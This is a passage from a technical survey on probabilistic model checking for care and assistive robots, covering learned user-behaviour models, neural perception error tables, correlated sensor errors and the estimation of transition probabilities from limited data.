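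They then fitted a standard set of glucose equations to each patient, combined these equations with a Markov chain of the patient's behaviour, and used PRISM to calculate what would happen if the behaviour changed. The table gives the share of glucose readings that are too low (below 70 mg/dL) or too high (above 180 mg/dL) for two of the patients.

| Patient and behaviour | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
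| Patient A, who usually raises the dose | 6.93% | 8.43% |
| Patient A, if they followed the suggestion | 0.02% | 10.33% |
| Patient B, who usually follows the suggestion | 0% | 43.92% |
| Patient B, if they usually raised the dose | 0% | 39.13% |

The habit that puts patient A in danger would slightly help patient B, so the same advice about it would not suit both. The fitted equations' estimates of a patient's share of low readings are off by one percentage point on average, well below the improvement of almost seven points predicted for patient A. Neither patient changed their behaviour, so the predictions are untested.

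A bigger concern is that the probability of a correction dose in the published model depends on the time of day but not on the current glucose reading. Real users take these doses because their glucose is high, but the simulated user might take one when it is already low. The model treats trust the same way, with the same chance of the user raising a suggested dose at every glucose level. Making these probabilities depend on glucose would fix this, but each one would then have to be estimated from a smaller portion of the patient's month of data.

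### What a Markov chain forgets

The Markov assumption is that the next step depends only on the present state. People violate it whenever their actions also depend on something the state leaves out.

Suppose a robot reminds someone to take their tablets, up to three times. They respond to the first reminder with probability 0.7. If they ignore it, they respond to the second with probability only 0.4, and if they ignore that too, to the third with probability 0.2. The chance that they miss the tablets is

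$$0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.144$$

An engineer who pools all the reminders in the robot's log will find that people respond to 58 per cent. A chain that uses this average for every reminder gives a miss probability of about $0.42^3$, or 0.075, roughly half the true figure. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct the error, but it would make the engineer more confident in the estimate.

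Here, putting the missing history into the state adds no states, because the robot already counts its reminders, and the engineer needs only three probabilities instead of one. In other models, adding history can increase both numbers much more. If someone switches between six activities, a chain that remembers the latest activity has 6 states, one that remembers the last two has 36, and one that remembers the last three has 216. The number of probabilities to estimate rises from 30 to 180 to 1,080.

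Adding memory to a model creates fewer extra states if the engineer knows which part of the past matters. Recording the person's previous location in the 324,000-state model of the home robot would multiply the states by up to 30, giving as many as 9.7 million. If each place has only about three neighbours, the factor is about three. A single fatigue level can summarise hours of activity, as in the hospital-corridor model. Users learn over weeks, so separate models for new and experienced users may be easier to build than one that counts every session.

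The way people use a phone app can change within months. In *Probabilistic Formal Analysis of App Usage to Inform Redesign*, Andrei, Calder and colleagues (2015) built Markov chains of at most 15 states from the logs of 489 users of AppTracker, an app that shows people how much they use their phones. Most people mixed two patterns of use, one centred on overall summaries and the other on particular periods, and the mix shifted over the first three months. The researchers had expected two kinds of user, each of whom might benefit from their own version of the app. A model that assigned each person permanently to one pattern would have been wrong for most of them.

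*Probabilistic Formal Modelling to Uncover and Interpret Interaction Styles* (Andrei, Calder and colleagues, 2023) models users as able to switch patterns mid-session. It adds a hidden state for the current pattern, which roughly doubles the size of the chain when there are two patterns. Among 322 users of the original app, average session lengths for the two patterns were about 4 and 102 steps in the first month, but between 5 and 9 steps for both in the second and third months. The behaviour of 600 users of a redesigned version also changed after the first month.

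A chain learned in the first month would therefore predict behaviour in the third poorly. Some of the change may come from people giving up the app, since only those who keep using it leave records. A care robot's logs could have the same bias if the people who find the robot hardest to use stop using it.

The app models are tiny, and the hard part was interpreting them. Andrei and colleagues tried models with two to five patterns and found no number that was best in general. They chose two or three because those were the most useful for redesigning the app, and they spent many hours naming the patterns. Another team could reasonably divide the same logs into different patterns.

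### An average user can hide a group at risk

The five-state dressing robot finishes with probability $0.8/(1-0.18\,r)$, where $r$ is the chance that it recovers from a snag the sensors have detected. Suppose that half the wearers can move their arm to help, which gives $r = 0.95$. The other half can't, and for them $r = 0.3$. (Both figures are invented.)

| Wearer | $r$ | Chance of finishing | Requirement of 0.9 |
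|---|---|---|---|
| Can move their arm | 0.95 | 0.965 | passes |
| Cannot move their arm | 0.3 | 0.846 | fails |
| "Average" wearer | 0.625 | 0.901 | passes |

The average wearer passes, but no actual wearer matches that average. With two dressings a day, a wearer in the second group would have about 113 aborted dressings a year, compared with 26 for one in the first. If only one wearer in ten belonged to the second group, the average wearer's chance of finishing would rise to 0.952, but each wearer in that group would still have about 113 aborted dressings a year.

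A mixture of people can also look like memory in pooled data. Before the first snag, the wearer's group is unknown, so the best estimate of $r$ is 0.625. After one successful recovery, the probability that the wearer is someone who can help rises to $0.95/(0.95+0.3) = 0.76$, and the estimated chance that the next recovery works rises to 0.79. Wearers would therefore seem to improve with practice in a pooled log, even if no individual changes. To tell the difference, the engineer needs to know which records came from which person.

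Recording the wearer's group in the state doubles the size of the model and lets the checker report a separate result for each group. The requirement also has to specify whether the robot should succeed in 90 per cent of all dressings or in 90 per cent of each wearer's dressings. Under the first version, good results for one wearer can offset bad results for another.

The patient groups that matter most may be too rare to appear in a study. In the insulin study, the three eating, four trust and three correction patterns allow 36 combinations, of which 18 occurred. Ten occurred in only one patient each, including the combination that gave patient A so many low readings. That combination might not have appeared in a slightly different set of 55 people.

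### A cognitive model of someone walking

A cognitive model is meant to describe how a person makes decisions, so that it can be used to predict their behaviour in places where nobody has recorded it. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, turned such a model into an MDP for a task in which a person walks along a path while avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. The data come from earlier experiments on walking, and the paper does not report how many people took part.

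The walker can go left, straight ahead or right. For each of the three goals (follow the path, avoid obstacles, collect litter), a table scores each move according to the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. The model adds up the scores, weighted by how much the person cares about each goal. It then turns the total $v_m$ for each move $m$ into a probability:

$$P(m) = \frac{e^{v_m/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{v_k/\tau}}$$

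The parameter $\tau$ controls how erratic the walker is. In one example from the paper, the scores are 0.53 for left, 0.66 for straight ahead and 0.30 for right. The walker goes straight ahead 93 per cent of the time when $\tau = 0.05$, but only 44 per cent of the time when $\tau = 0.5$.

Because the tables use distances and angles rather than named rooms, an engineer can apply them to a new floor plan, which is impossible with a log of movements around one home. However, the probabilities vary with location and with which objects are nearest, so the PRISM files reached 100,000 lines.

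| Model | Grid | States | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 21 × 21 | 3.2 million | about 5 minutes |
| Person and robot | 8 × 8 | 16 million | 20 hours |
| Person and robot | 11 × 11 | 74 million | 198 hours |

Checking one property of the 16-million-state model took another three hours. Junges and colleagues found that the models had so many different probabilities that bisimulation could not reduce them and the decision diagrams became much larger. One diagram for the person alone had 40,441 terminal nodes. A model of the home robot would have the same problem if it used measured handover probabilities.

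Model checking exposed faults in the cognitive model. Simulated people often walked in wavy lines, and many had a substantial chance of leaving the grid. Junges and colleagues attribute the wavy lines to the scoring, which rewards reaching the next point on the path but does not penalise walking in circles. The tables also contain no information about the edge of the grid. A robot that planned around this model would prepare for movements that real people rarely make.

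They describe two assumptions as "rough estimates", namely that the walker has no memory and that a single $\tau$ covers all variation in behaviour. They also had no suitable data on how people avoid moving robots, so the modelled walker either ignores the robot or treats it as a stationary obstacle. The tables might also be wrong for someone with a walking frame or poor eyesight.

### When the user may do anything

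The walking model also leaves some choices open. On a grid, two obstacles are often equally near, and the tables don't determine which one the walker reacts to. In the example above, reacting to the other obstacle changes the scores to 0.53, 0.93 and 0.42, and raises the chance of going straight ahead from 93 to 99.96 per cent at $\tau = 0.05$. The gap between the lowest and highest probability of reaching the other side under these choices shows how much the missing information matters. Junges and colleagues found that this gap was significant unless the walker was very erratic.

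Adding a robot made the model a stochastic game, and the tool had no decision-diagram engine for such games. Letting the robot control both kinds of choice turned the game back into an MDP, and the tool then built the 74-million-state version in 19 seconds instead of 198 hours. However, this resolves every tie in the robot's favor, so the result may be too optimistic.

Those open choices are narrow, and an engineer could go further by assuming nothing about the user. In the reminder example, the person could then ignore every reminder, so the worst-case probability of missing the tablets would be 1. The best-case probability would be 0. Both values would be the same for a louder robot, a politer robot or one that gave twenty reminders. The analysis is conservative, but it can't help anyone choose between designs because any requirement that depends on the person's cooperation will fail.

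Learned probabilities distinguish between designs, but only for the people and period they came from. Suppose a wearer with $r = 0.95$ has a stroke and $r$ falls to 0.3. The old model still gives a 0.965 chance of finishing, but the real chance is now 0.846. If the robot waits for two failed recoveries in a row before it checks the model, the wait will average about nine days at two dressings a day, because most dressings have no snag. A carer could tell the robot about the stroke much sooner.

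The right approach depends on the requirement. A rule that a dispenser must never release a second dose should hold however often the person presses the button, so the engineer should leave the person's behaviour unconstrained in the model. The requirement can still pass because a lock can enforce it without the person's cooperation. But taking the first dose depends on the person, so a worst case that includes total refusal is uninformative.

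There are useful compromises between the two. The engineer could assume that the person responds to each reminder with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, which puts the chance of missing the tablets between 0.008 and 0.125. The engineer could also model several known types of user, fix the type at the start of each run, and have the checker compute the result for the worst type. For the two groups of wearers, this gives 0.846, which the developers can try to improve.

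A list of known types covers only the people someone thought to include. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by learning eating, trust and correction separately, which lets them analyse all 36 combinations, including the 18 that none of their patients showed. Their analysis still leaves out any eating or trust pattern absent from the clinic, and the patterns of people whose illness or disability kept them from using a pump.

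The participants in these studies only partly resemble the users of a care robot. The pump users had a long-term illness but managed their own treatment, and the app users had chosen to track their phone use. The 2025 Edinburgh study by Contreras and colleagues recruited older adults living alone, who are a closer match, but its models contain no probabilities.

Surveys of the field don't establish how common such studies are. *A Systematic Review on the Applications of Uppaal* (Grobelna, Gajewski and Karatkevich, 2025) sorted 188 studies from 2022 and 2023 by subject. Medicine accounted for 6 or 7 per cent, robotics for 5 per cent, and models of how people use a service for 1 per cent. These categories don't show how many studies had older or disabled participants.

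A probabilistic version of the Edinburgh study could test directly whether learned behaviour transfers over time and between people. The researchers would fit a model to data from each resident's first month, then use it to predict that resident's sixth month and another resident's first month. If the predictions were no better for the same resident than for the other, building personal models would be hard to justify.

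## Sensor studies: perception errors as probabilities

Most of the models so far assume that the robot knows where the person is and whether a sleeve has snagged. A real robot has to work this out from a camera, a force sensor or a fall detector, often with a neural network. This is a program that learns from examples to turn sensor readings into an answer such as "snag" or "no snag". A model checker can't go through everything such a network might do, because there are too many possible inputs. Even for a small 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has over 24,000 digits.

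Engineers therefore replace the sensor and the network with a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. They run the network on examples with known answers and count its mistakes. If it misses 10 snags out of 100, the model moves from "snag" to "snag detected" with probability 0.9 and to "snag missed" with probability 0.1. For a detector with two possible answers, the table has four entries, regardless of the network's size.

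### From test results to a controller

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, use such tables to design controllers. Their first application is a mobile robot that might carry goods in a warehouse. At each stop on its route, a neural network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course with another moving object, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing without a collision, and should lose as little time as possible.

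They first test the network on data held out of its training, then sort its answers by how far the controller can trust them. An answer passes one check if the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8. It passes another if no small change to the input could change the answer. The table shows the counts for the confidence check, where "trusted" means that the answer passed.

| True situation | Trusted alarm | Untrusted alarm | Trusted all-clear | Untrusted all-clear |
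|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course (5,621 cases) | 2,302 (41%) | 2,786 (50%) | 180 (3%) | 353 (6%) |
| Not on a collision course (43,379 cases) | 1,266 (3%) | 8,447 (19%) | 25,095 (58%) | 8,571 (20%) |

The percentages in each row add up to 100, so a Markov chain can use them directly as probabilities. (The paper's formula gives these values, but its worked example divides by smaller totals, which makes each row add up to 200 per cent.)

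Next, the engineer writes a Markov chain of the robot as if its perception were perfect, and a program adds the network's errors. Whenever the true situation changes in the new chain, one of the four outputs is drawn at random, using the probabilities in the matrix row for that situation. The chain's state then contains both the true situation and the output. If the engineer left the decision to wait as an open choice, the checker would base it on the true situation, which the real robot can't see. Calinescu and colleagues prevent this by giving each output its own probability of waiting, which doesn't depend on the true situation.

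The last step is to choose those probabilities. With one check there are four, and trying each in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers. PRISM evaluates them all. The engineer then discards any that fall below 0.9 and keeps those that no other controller beats on both safety and time. This took less than an hour on a laptop.

The program printed in the paper mistakenly counts an empty path as a collision, because it starts with the robot marked as on a collision course and doesn't clear the mark if nothing is there. Even perfect perception could then reach only 0.75. The published controllers reach 0.9, so they presumably come from a corrected version. The following results use the paper's probabilities but count an empty path as safe.

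| When the robot waits | Chance of no collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.800 | 10.5 s |
| After any alarm | 0.972 | 12.3 s |
| After anything except a trusted all-clear | 0.988 | 14.0 s |
| After any alarm and 83% of all-clears, ignoring trust | 0.988 | 22.6 s |
| Only when truly on a collision course (perfect perception) | 1 | 11.2 s |

The controllers in the third and fourth rows are equally safe, but the one that uses the confidence check is over eight seconds faster. In this model, a trusted all-clear is wrong 1.8 per cent of the time and an untrusted one 9.6 per cent, so the robot can limit its waiting to untrusted all-clears. Calinescu and colleagues found that adding one check improved the controllers much more than adding a second.

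They also prove that an extra check never makes the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. The proof assumes that the error rates are known, but in practice each extra check doubles the number of tables that must be filled from the same test data. Another theorem shows that if no controller can meet a requirement with perfect perception, none can meet it with the network either.

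### Keeping drivers attentive

The second application is a self-driving car that may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movements, heart rate and other data. The controller chooses among eight combinations of light, sound and vibration. The expected risk over a 45-minute trip may not exceed 100, and the expected nuisance may not exceed 6,000, both in the model's own units.

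With both checks, the controller has to react to 12 kinds of output, which allows about 69 billion controllers. Calinescu and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The search was limited to 200,000 evaluations and ran for five hours on five processors. For comparison, they also designed controllers assuming that the network is always right, and none of these was expected to stay within both limits.

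The checks also have to run while the car is moving. Checking one answer took between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds, which is a negligible delay for a driver who has lost concentration. But a dressing arm moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel about 2 centimetres in 110 milliseconds.

Neither application is a care task. The collision network receives five numbers from a simulator, such as the other object's speed and direction, rather than images. The driver data come from people in a driving-simulator study. Calinescu and colleagues used 25 per cent of the data for testing, but they don't mention separating the training and test data by driver. If the same people appear in both sets, the table may be too optimistic about a new driver.

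### Three frames, one cause

Suppose a detector misses a snag in one camera frame in ten, and a dressing robot overlooks a snag only if the detector misses it in three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of overlooking a snag is $0.1^3 = 0.001$. If every miss instead happens because a fold of cloth hides the snag in all three frames, the probability is 0.1. Both cases have the same table of single-frame errors, but with 200 snags a year, the robot would overlook one every five years in the first case and 20 a year in the second.

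Real errors probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Let $c$ be the chance that a shared cause spoils every frame, and $m$ the miss rate per frame otherwise. The chance of missing a snag in all of $n$ frames is

$$c + (1-c)\,m^n$$

If half of the single-frame misses have a shared cause, then $c = 0.05$ and $m \approx 0.053$. The probability that every frame misses the snag is 0.0501 for three frames and 0.05 for ten, and adding more frames can't bring it below $c$.

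The model that Calinescu and colleagues use treats errors in successive observations as independent. In a harmless situation, it gives the collision network a 1 in 1,800 chance of raising five false alarms in a row. But if a parked wheelchair reliably triggered a similar network, a robot that always waits after an alarm would never move. The farm-robot model of Adam and colleagues makes the same assumption, under which its good detector misses a person at both distances with probability 0.0001. If the misses aren't independent, that probability could be as high as 0.01.

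Assuming that errors are independent can also make a robot's state estimate needlessly broad. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tests cases where one event, such as bad lighting, corrupts several features of a scene at once. One estimator had the correct error rate for each feature but treated the errors as independent. To include the true situation with the required probability, it had to keep up to 4.6 times as many possible situations as an estimator that modelled the shared cause. It did not miss the true situation more often. The experiment is synthetic, with assumed rates for the shared event, and covers several features in one scene rather than repeated looks at one snag.

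An engineer can fix the three-frame model without a better network. The simplest way is to test the network on short video sequences and count how often it misses the same snag in all three frames. Alternatively, the engineer can add a yes/no variable to the model for whether something hides the snag, with a separate error rate for each value. This at most doubles the number of states, but the engineer has to find out how often cloth hides a snag.

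### Lighting, clothes and bodies

An error table also averages over the conditions in the test data. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues measured the effect on TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of the taxiway. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. The researchers built a separate error table for each condition and used PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline.

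| Lighting over 40 steps | Worst-case chance of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

Using the single table amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one step to the next. The resulting figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. The errors in the dark also followed a pattern. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network was right 499 times but gave one particular wrong heading 621 times. A controller that acts on that output will keep steering the same way, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

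Separate tables added little computing time. Watson and colleagues solved each condition once, in about 80 seconds in total for the aircraft, and combined the results by multiplying matrices. They also prove a bound for conditions that change in an unknown order. If each stretch of time has a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves the system in a suitable state for the next one, the probability of failure over $k$ stretches is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For 30 stretches at 1 per cent each, this is 26 per cent. The bound is cautious, but it doesn't require the engineer to predict when conditions such as lighting will change.

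The method relies on an expert to list the conditions and collect data for each. For dressing, two kinds of lighting, four kinds of garment and three kinds of arm movement would need 24 tables. Even 2,400 test snags, which would be a lot to collect, would provide an average of only 100 per table. If everyone in the test had bare arms, no table would cover a bandaged arm.

Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only if the test data represent what the system will meet in use. Their example is an outdoor vision system trained in summer that then has to work in snow. A follow-up, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), updates the network during operation, measures its errors again and computes a new controller. This could help a care robot adapt to a new home, but someone would have to label the new data correctly, because a snag that nobody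 noticed would be counted as a correct "no snag".

### Comparing the table with the real detector

A table of error probabilities can be accurate for single images and still lead to wrong results for the whole system, because each decision changes what the camera sees next. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in closed loop, meaning that the output of the detector, a widely used object-recognition network called YOLO11, controlled the braking of a simulated car.

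In the first 500 runs, the car drove towards an obstacle at a steady 6 metres per second, producing 181,000 results. These gave a detection rate for each range of distances. In another 500 runs, the detector controlled the brakes and the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these, so the true chance of stopping safely was about 0.34. The model with a plain table of detection rates gave a range for this chance, because it left some details of the car's movement open. The range never contained the true value, however finely the distance was divided.

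The paper's own method replaces each rate with a range to allow for limited data (the subject of the next section) and for changes in detection within each stretch of road. The resulting ranges contained the true value every time, but they became wide when the stretches were long.

Limited data probably explains little of the plain table's failure. Each five-metre stretch has over 4,000 images, enough to estimate a rate to within about 1.5 percentage points if the images are independent. But each run supplied about 360 images of the same obstacle, so the same errors may recur in many of them. The wider ranges may account for some of this repetition, but the model still assumes that each detection depends only on the car's current state.

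The test also used the same simulator as the table, so it doesn't show what would happen in a new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by building a set of possible systems consistent with the original data, checking them all, and then measuring how well the assumptions hold in the new environment. Its two case studies are a synthetic route-following task and a standard control problem in which a car uses camera images to get up a hill.

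### Controllers that remember

The controllers that Calinescu and colleagues compute use only the network's latest output. A POMDP lets a controller combine it with earlier outputs, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues name POMDPs as the model for autonomous systems with unreliable sensors. Calinescu and colleagues considered a POMDP but rejected it because the available tools could not handle their combination of limits and competing goals.

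With four possible outputs, ten readings can produce over a million different sequences to remember, and no algorithm solves the problem for every POMDP. A compromise is to remember only the last few outputs. For a detector with two possible outputs, keeping the last three multiplies the number of states by at most eight.

Memory can also make correlated errors more dangerous. In the collision example, one untrusted all-clear leaves a 9.6 per cent chance that the robot is on a collision course. If the situation stays the same and the errors are independent, three all-clears in a row reduce this to 1.1 per cent, and a controller with memory would treat going ahead as safer. But if a single cause produced all three answers, the chance is still 9.6 per cent. The POMDP can allow for this only if the engineer includes the shared cause in the hidden state and knows how often it occurs.

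## Estimation studies: transition probabilities from limited data

Chi and colleagues call finding precise probabilities a central challenge in applying model checking to real systems. Engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities by counting events, and some of the most important events are rare. In the five-state dressing chain, this problem is greatest for the recovery rate $r$, which must be at least 0.617 for the robot to meet the completion requirement of 0.9.

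Suppose a team observes 20 recovery attempts and 16 succeed. The estimated recovery rate is 0.8, which gives a completion probability of 0.935 and seems to meet the requirement. But a robot with a true recovery rate of 0.6, too low to meet the requirement, would still recover in 16 or more of 20 attempts about one time in twenty.

A confidence interval allows for this kind of luck. With $n$ trials, a fraction $\hat p$ of successes, and $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, the Wilson interval is

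$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

An interval calculated this way contains the true value in about 95 per cent of experiments. For 16 recoveries in 20 attempts, the interval for $r$ is 0.584 to 0.919, which gives a completion probability between 0.894 and 0.959. That range includes the required 0.9, so the data don't show whether the robot meets the requirement. For 160 recoveries in 200 attempts, the interval is 0.739 to 0.850 and the completion probability is between 0.923 and 0.944, so the robot passes. The team therefore needs to observe more recovery attempts. A faster model checker would not help, because the calculation is a single division.

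How many more depends on how close the robot is to the threshold $p_0$. The Wilson interval clears it when

$$n \ge \frac{z^2\,p_0(1-p_0)}{(\hat p - p_0)^2}$$

The team needs to observe 28 recovery attempts if 80 per cent of them succeed, but about 850 if 65 per cent do. At two dressings a day, the robot attempts a recovery about 0.4 times a day, so collecting 28 attempts takes about ten weeks and collecting 850 takes almost six years.

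### Three unknowns instead of one

The chain's other two probabilities, which this calculation treats as known, also have to be estimated from data. To see 200 recoveries, the team would need to record about 1,111 attempts at dressing. For 95 per cent confidence that all three intervals are right, the engineer can allow each a 1.67 per cent chance of being wrong, which makes each interval wider.

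| Probability | Count | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt succeeds | 889 of 1,111 | 0.770 to 0.827 |
| The sensors detect a snag | 200 of 222 | 0.842 to 0.939 |
| A recovery works | 160 of 200 | 0.724 to 0.859 |

Completion now lies between 0.896 and 0.961, so the requirement is undecided again.

The engineer could also ignore the chain and count completed dressings. The 1,111 attempts belong to 951 dressings, because 160 of the attempts followed a successful recovery. Of these dressings, 889 were completed, which gives an interval of 0.917 to 0.949 and a clear pass. The chain's interval is wider because it allows for all three probabilities being at the bad end of their ranges at once, which is unlikely.

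For a robot that will not change, the direct count is the better evidence. The chain becomes useful when something changes. If the team fits a new snag sensor, the 951 dressings no longer describe the robot, but the chain needs new data only for the second row of the table, provided the sensor affects nothing else.

### Finding the worst case within the ranges

In an interval model, each transition has a range of probabilities and the checker looks for the worst combination. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, give the equation for the best policy under the worst probabilities:

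$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,V(s')$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of all probability distributions that stay within the ranges. The equation is the ordinary MDP equation with an extra minimum inside it.

That minimum is easy to compute. Suppose that a response to a snag has three outcomes. The robot frees the sleeve with probability 0.6 to 0.8, has to try again with probability 0.1 to 0.3, or aborts with probability 0.05 to 0.2. From these outcomes, the chances of eventually finishing are 0.93, 0.6 and 0. The checker starts with the lowest allowed probabilities, which add up to 0.75. It then gives as much as possible of the remaining 0.25 to the worst outcome, which raises the abort probability to 0.2. The last 0.1 goes to the next worst outcome, trying again. The result is

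$$0.6 \times 0.93 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.678$$

Assigning as much probability as possible to the best outcomes first gives 0.834 instead. The checker repeats this calculation for every state and action each time it updates the values, so an interval model takes somewhat longer to solve than an ordinary model of the same size, but the intervals don't cause another state-space explosion.

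Small uncertainties in transition probabilities can produce a large uncertainty in the result. Volk and colleagues replaced the 1/6 chance of each face of the Orchard die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The highest achievable chance of winning, which was 0.63 with the exact probabilities, then ranged from 0.43 in the worst case to 0.80 in the best case. Estimating the chance of one face to within 1/36, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 690 rolls. Small errors in these chances have a large effect because the players roll the die about 22 times in a game. Errors also build up when a care robot repeats the same uncertain step many times in a task.

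### Probabilities that share a cause

The checker picks the probabilities separately for each state of the game, so the worst case for Orchard may also involve a die whose bias changes from state to state, although a real die has the same bias throughout.

In a care model, this can turn a pass into an undecided result. Suppose that pulling on a sleeve works with probability 0.95 when the person is sitting and 0.85 when they are standing, while straightening the back of the coat works with probability 0.85 when they are sitting and 0.95 when they are standing. At each step, they are sitting with the same unknown probability $q$, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance that both steps work is

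$$(0.85 + 0.1q)(0.95 - 0.1q)$$

This is about 0.81 for every $q$ in the range. An interval model gives each step a range of 0.88 to 0.92, and multiplying the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds gives 0.774 to 0.846. The worst case assumes that people mostly stand for the sleeve and mostly sit for the back of the coat. If the requirement is 0.8, the robot meets it, but the interval model's lower bound is too low to prove this.

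Schnitzer and colleagues keep track of such links. In their example, a rover on Mars communicates over two unreliable satellite channels, and the chance of contact at each position is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$. The weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known, but the reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are not. Each measured interval from $l$ to $u$ gives a constraint

$$l \le v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 \le u$$

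and the true reliabilities have to satisfy all the constraints together. Data from one position therefore narrow the range at every other position, including ones the rover has never visited.

Finding the best policy against a single worst pair of reliabilities is NP-hard in general, so they use three conservative approximations. The tightest allows the worst-case point in the allowed region to differ between states, and solves a small linear program for every state and action at each update. Another uses linear programs once, at the start, to shrink the interval for each distinct formula, and then solves an ordinary interval model. The third computes a range for each unknown parameter, which takes fewer linear programs but can give looser results. In the coat example, all three narrow the range of $q$ by combining the evidence from both steps. They would not help if $q$ really could be anywhere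 between 0.3 and 0.7, because they still allow a different $q$ at each step.

The method, implemented in PRISM, gave substantially tighter ranges than learning each interval separately. The largest test model had 1.7 million states but only six unknown parameters. One set of tests used 100,000 sampled runs of each model. Collecting that many runs is easy in a simulator, but would take 137 years with a robot that dresses one person twice a day.

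### How much data a large model needs

The home robot from the theory section shows how much data estimation needs without any links. The smaller version has 324,000 states and about 1.3 million transitions. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole model, each interval can have at most a 0.00000004 probability of being wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating every probability to within 0.05 then requires about 3,550 visits to each state, or 1.15 billion steps in total. If each step took a minute and the robot visited all states equally often, collecting the data would take almost 2,200 years. Storm can solve a model of similar size in seconds.

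The strict confidence level increases the number of observations needed only fivefold. The number is large mainly because each state is learned separately. If the whole model depends on 12 unknown probabilities, such as a handover success rate for each of several fatigue levels, the engineer can pool observations from all the states that share a probability and reach the same precision with about 15,000 observations. But pooling works only if the probability is the same across those states, which is an assumption about the home and the person.

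*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) reduces the data needed in a related way. A factored model has a separate table for each variable, and each table depends on only a few of the other variables. For instance, battery drain depends on how far the robot drives but not on whether the person has taken their medicine, so every trip provides data for the same battery table. The method guarantees a lower bound on performance after any fixed number of samples, and in the paper's experiments it needed fewer samples than methods that treat each state as a whole.

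Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when they are recalculated repeatedly as data arrive. This affects both a robot that recalculates its intervals after every dressing and a simulator that keeps running until its interval is narrow enough. Confidence sequences are wider intervals that hold at every recalculation simultaneously, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to MDPs.

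### Choosing what to measure next

Extra data can help far more for one probability than the same amount would for another. In the three-row table above, the uncertainty about recoveries shifts the completion probability by about 0.013 either way, compared with 0.011 for attempts and 0.008 for detection. Recovery data are also the easiest to collect, because the team can cause snags on purpose. If they induce 200 more snags and the robot recovers from 80 per cent of them, the worst-case completion probability rises from 0.896 to just over 0.900, which meets the requirement. Waiting for 200 more natural recoveries would take another 16 months.

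*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that repeatedly decides which components to test next. How much this saves over testing every component equally depends on the resources each test requires and how strongly each component affects the result.

A snag that a tester induces by holding a sleeve back may be easier to free than one caused by a stiff elbow, and no such tool can correct for the difference.

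### Bayesian estimates and old data

Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, which describes beliefs about the unknown probability before the trials, and revises it using the results. If the engineer's prior treats every value of $r$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 16 successes in 20 trials give an average $r$ of 0.773 and a 95 per cent probability that $r$ is above 0.617. This result is more informative than "undecided", but it depends on the prior. With the same data, a more sceptical engineer, whose prior is equivalent to ten earlier trials with five successes, would get an 84 per cent probability that $r$ is above 0.617.

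Rafiq and colleagues use a Bayesian update in the dressing robot and give old observations less weight, so that the robot can adapt to changes in the wearer. After $k$ observations, the estimate for the transition from state $i$ to state $j$ is

$$p^{(k)}_{ij} = \frac{c_0}{c_0+k}\,p^{(0)}_{ij} + \frac{k}{c_0+k}\cdot\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} w_l\,x^{(l)}_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} w_l}, \qquad w_l = \alpha^{-(t_k - t_l)}$$

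The first term is the starting estimate $p^{(0)}_{ij}$, which counts as much as $c_0$ observations. In the second term, $x^{(l)}_{ij}$ is 1 if observation $l$ was a move to $j$ and 0 otherwise. The observation's weight $w_l$ shrinks with its age, $t_k - t_l$, unless $\alpha = 1$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the weight shrink faster.

In an invented example, the starting estimate of $r$ is 0.8 and $c_0 = 10$. The robot attempts ten recoveries, one per unit of time. The first six succeed and the last four fail.

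| $\alpha$ | Weighted success rate | New estimate of $r$ | At least 0.617? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ageing) | 0.60 | 0.70 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.49 | no |

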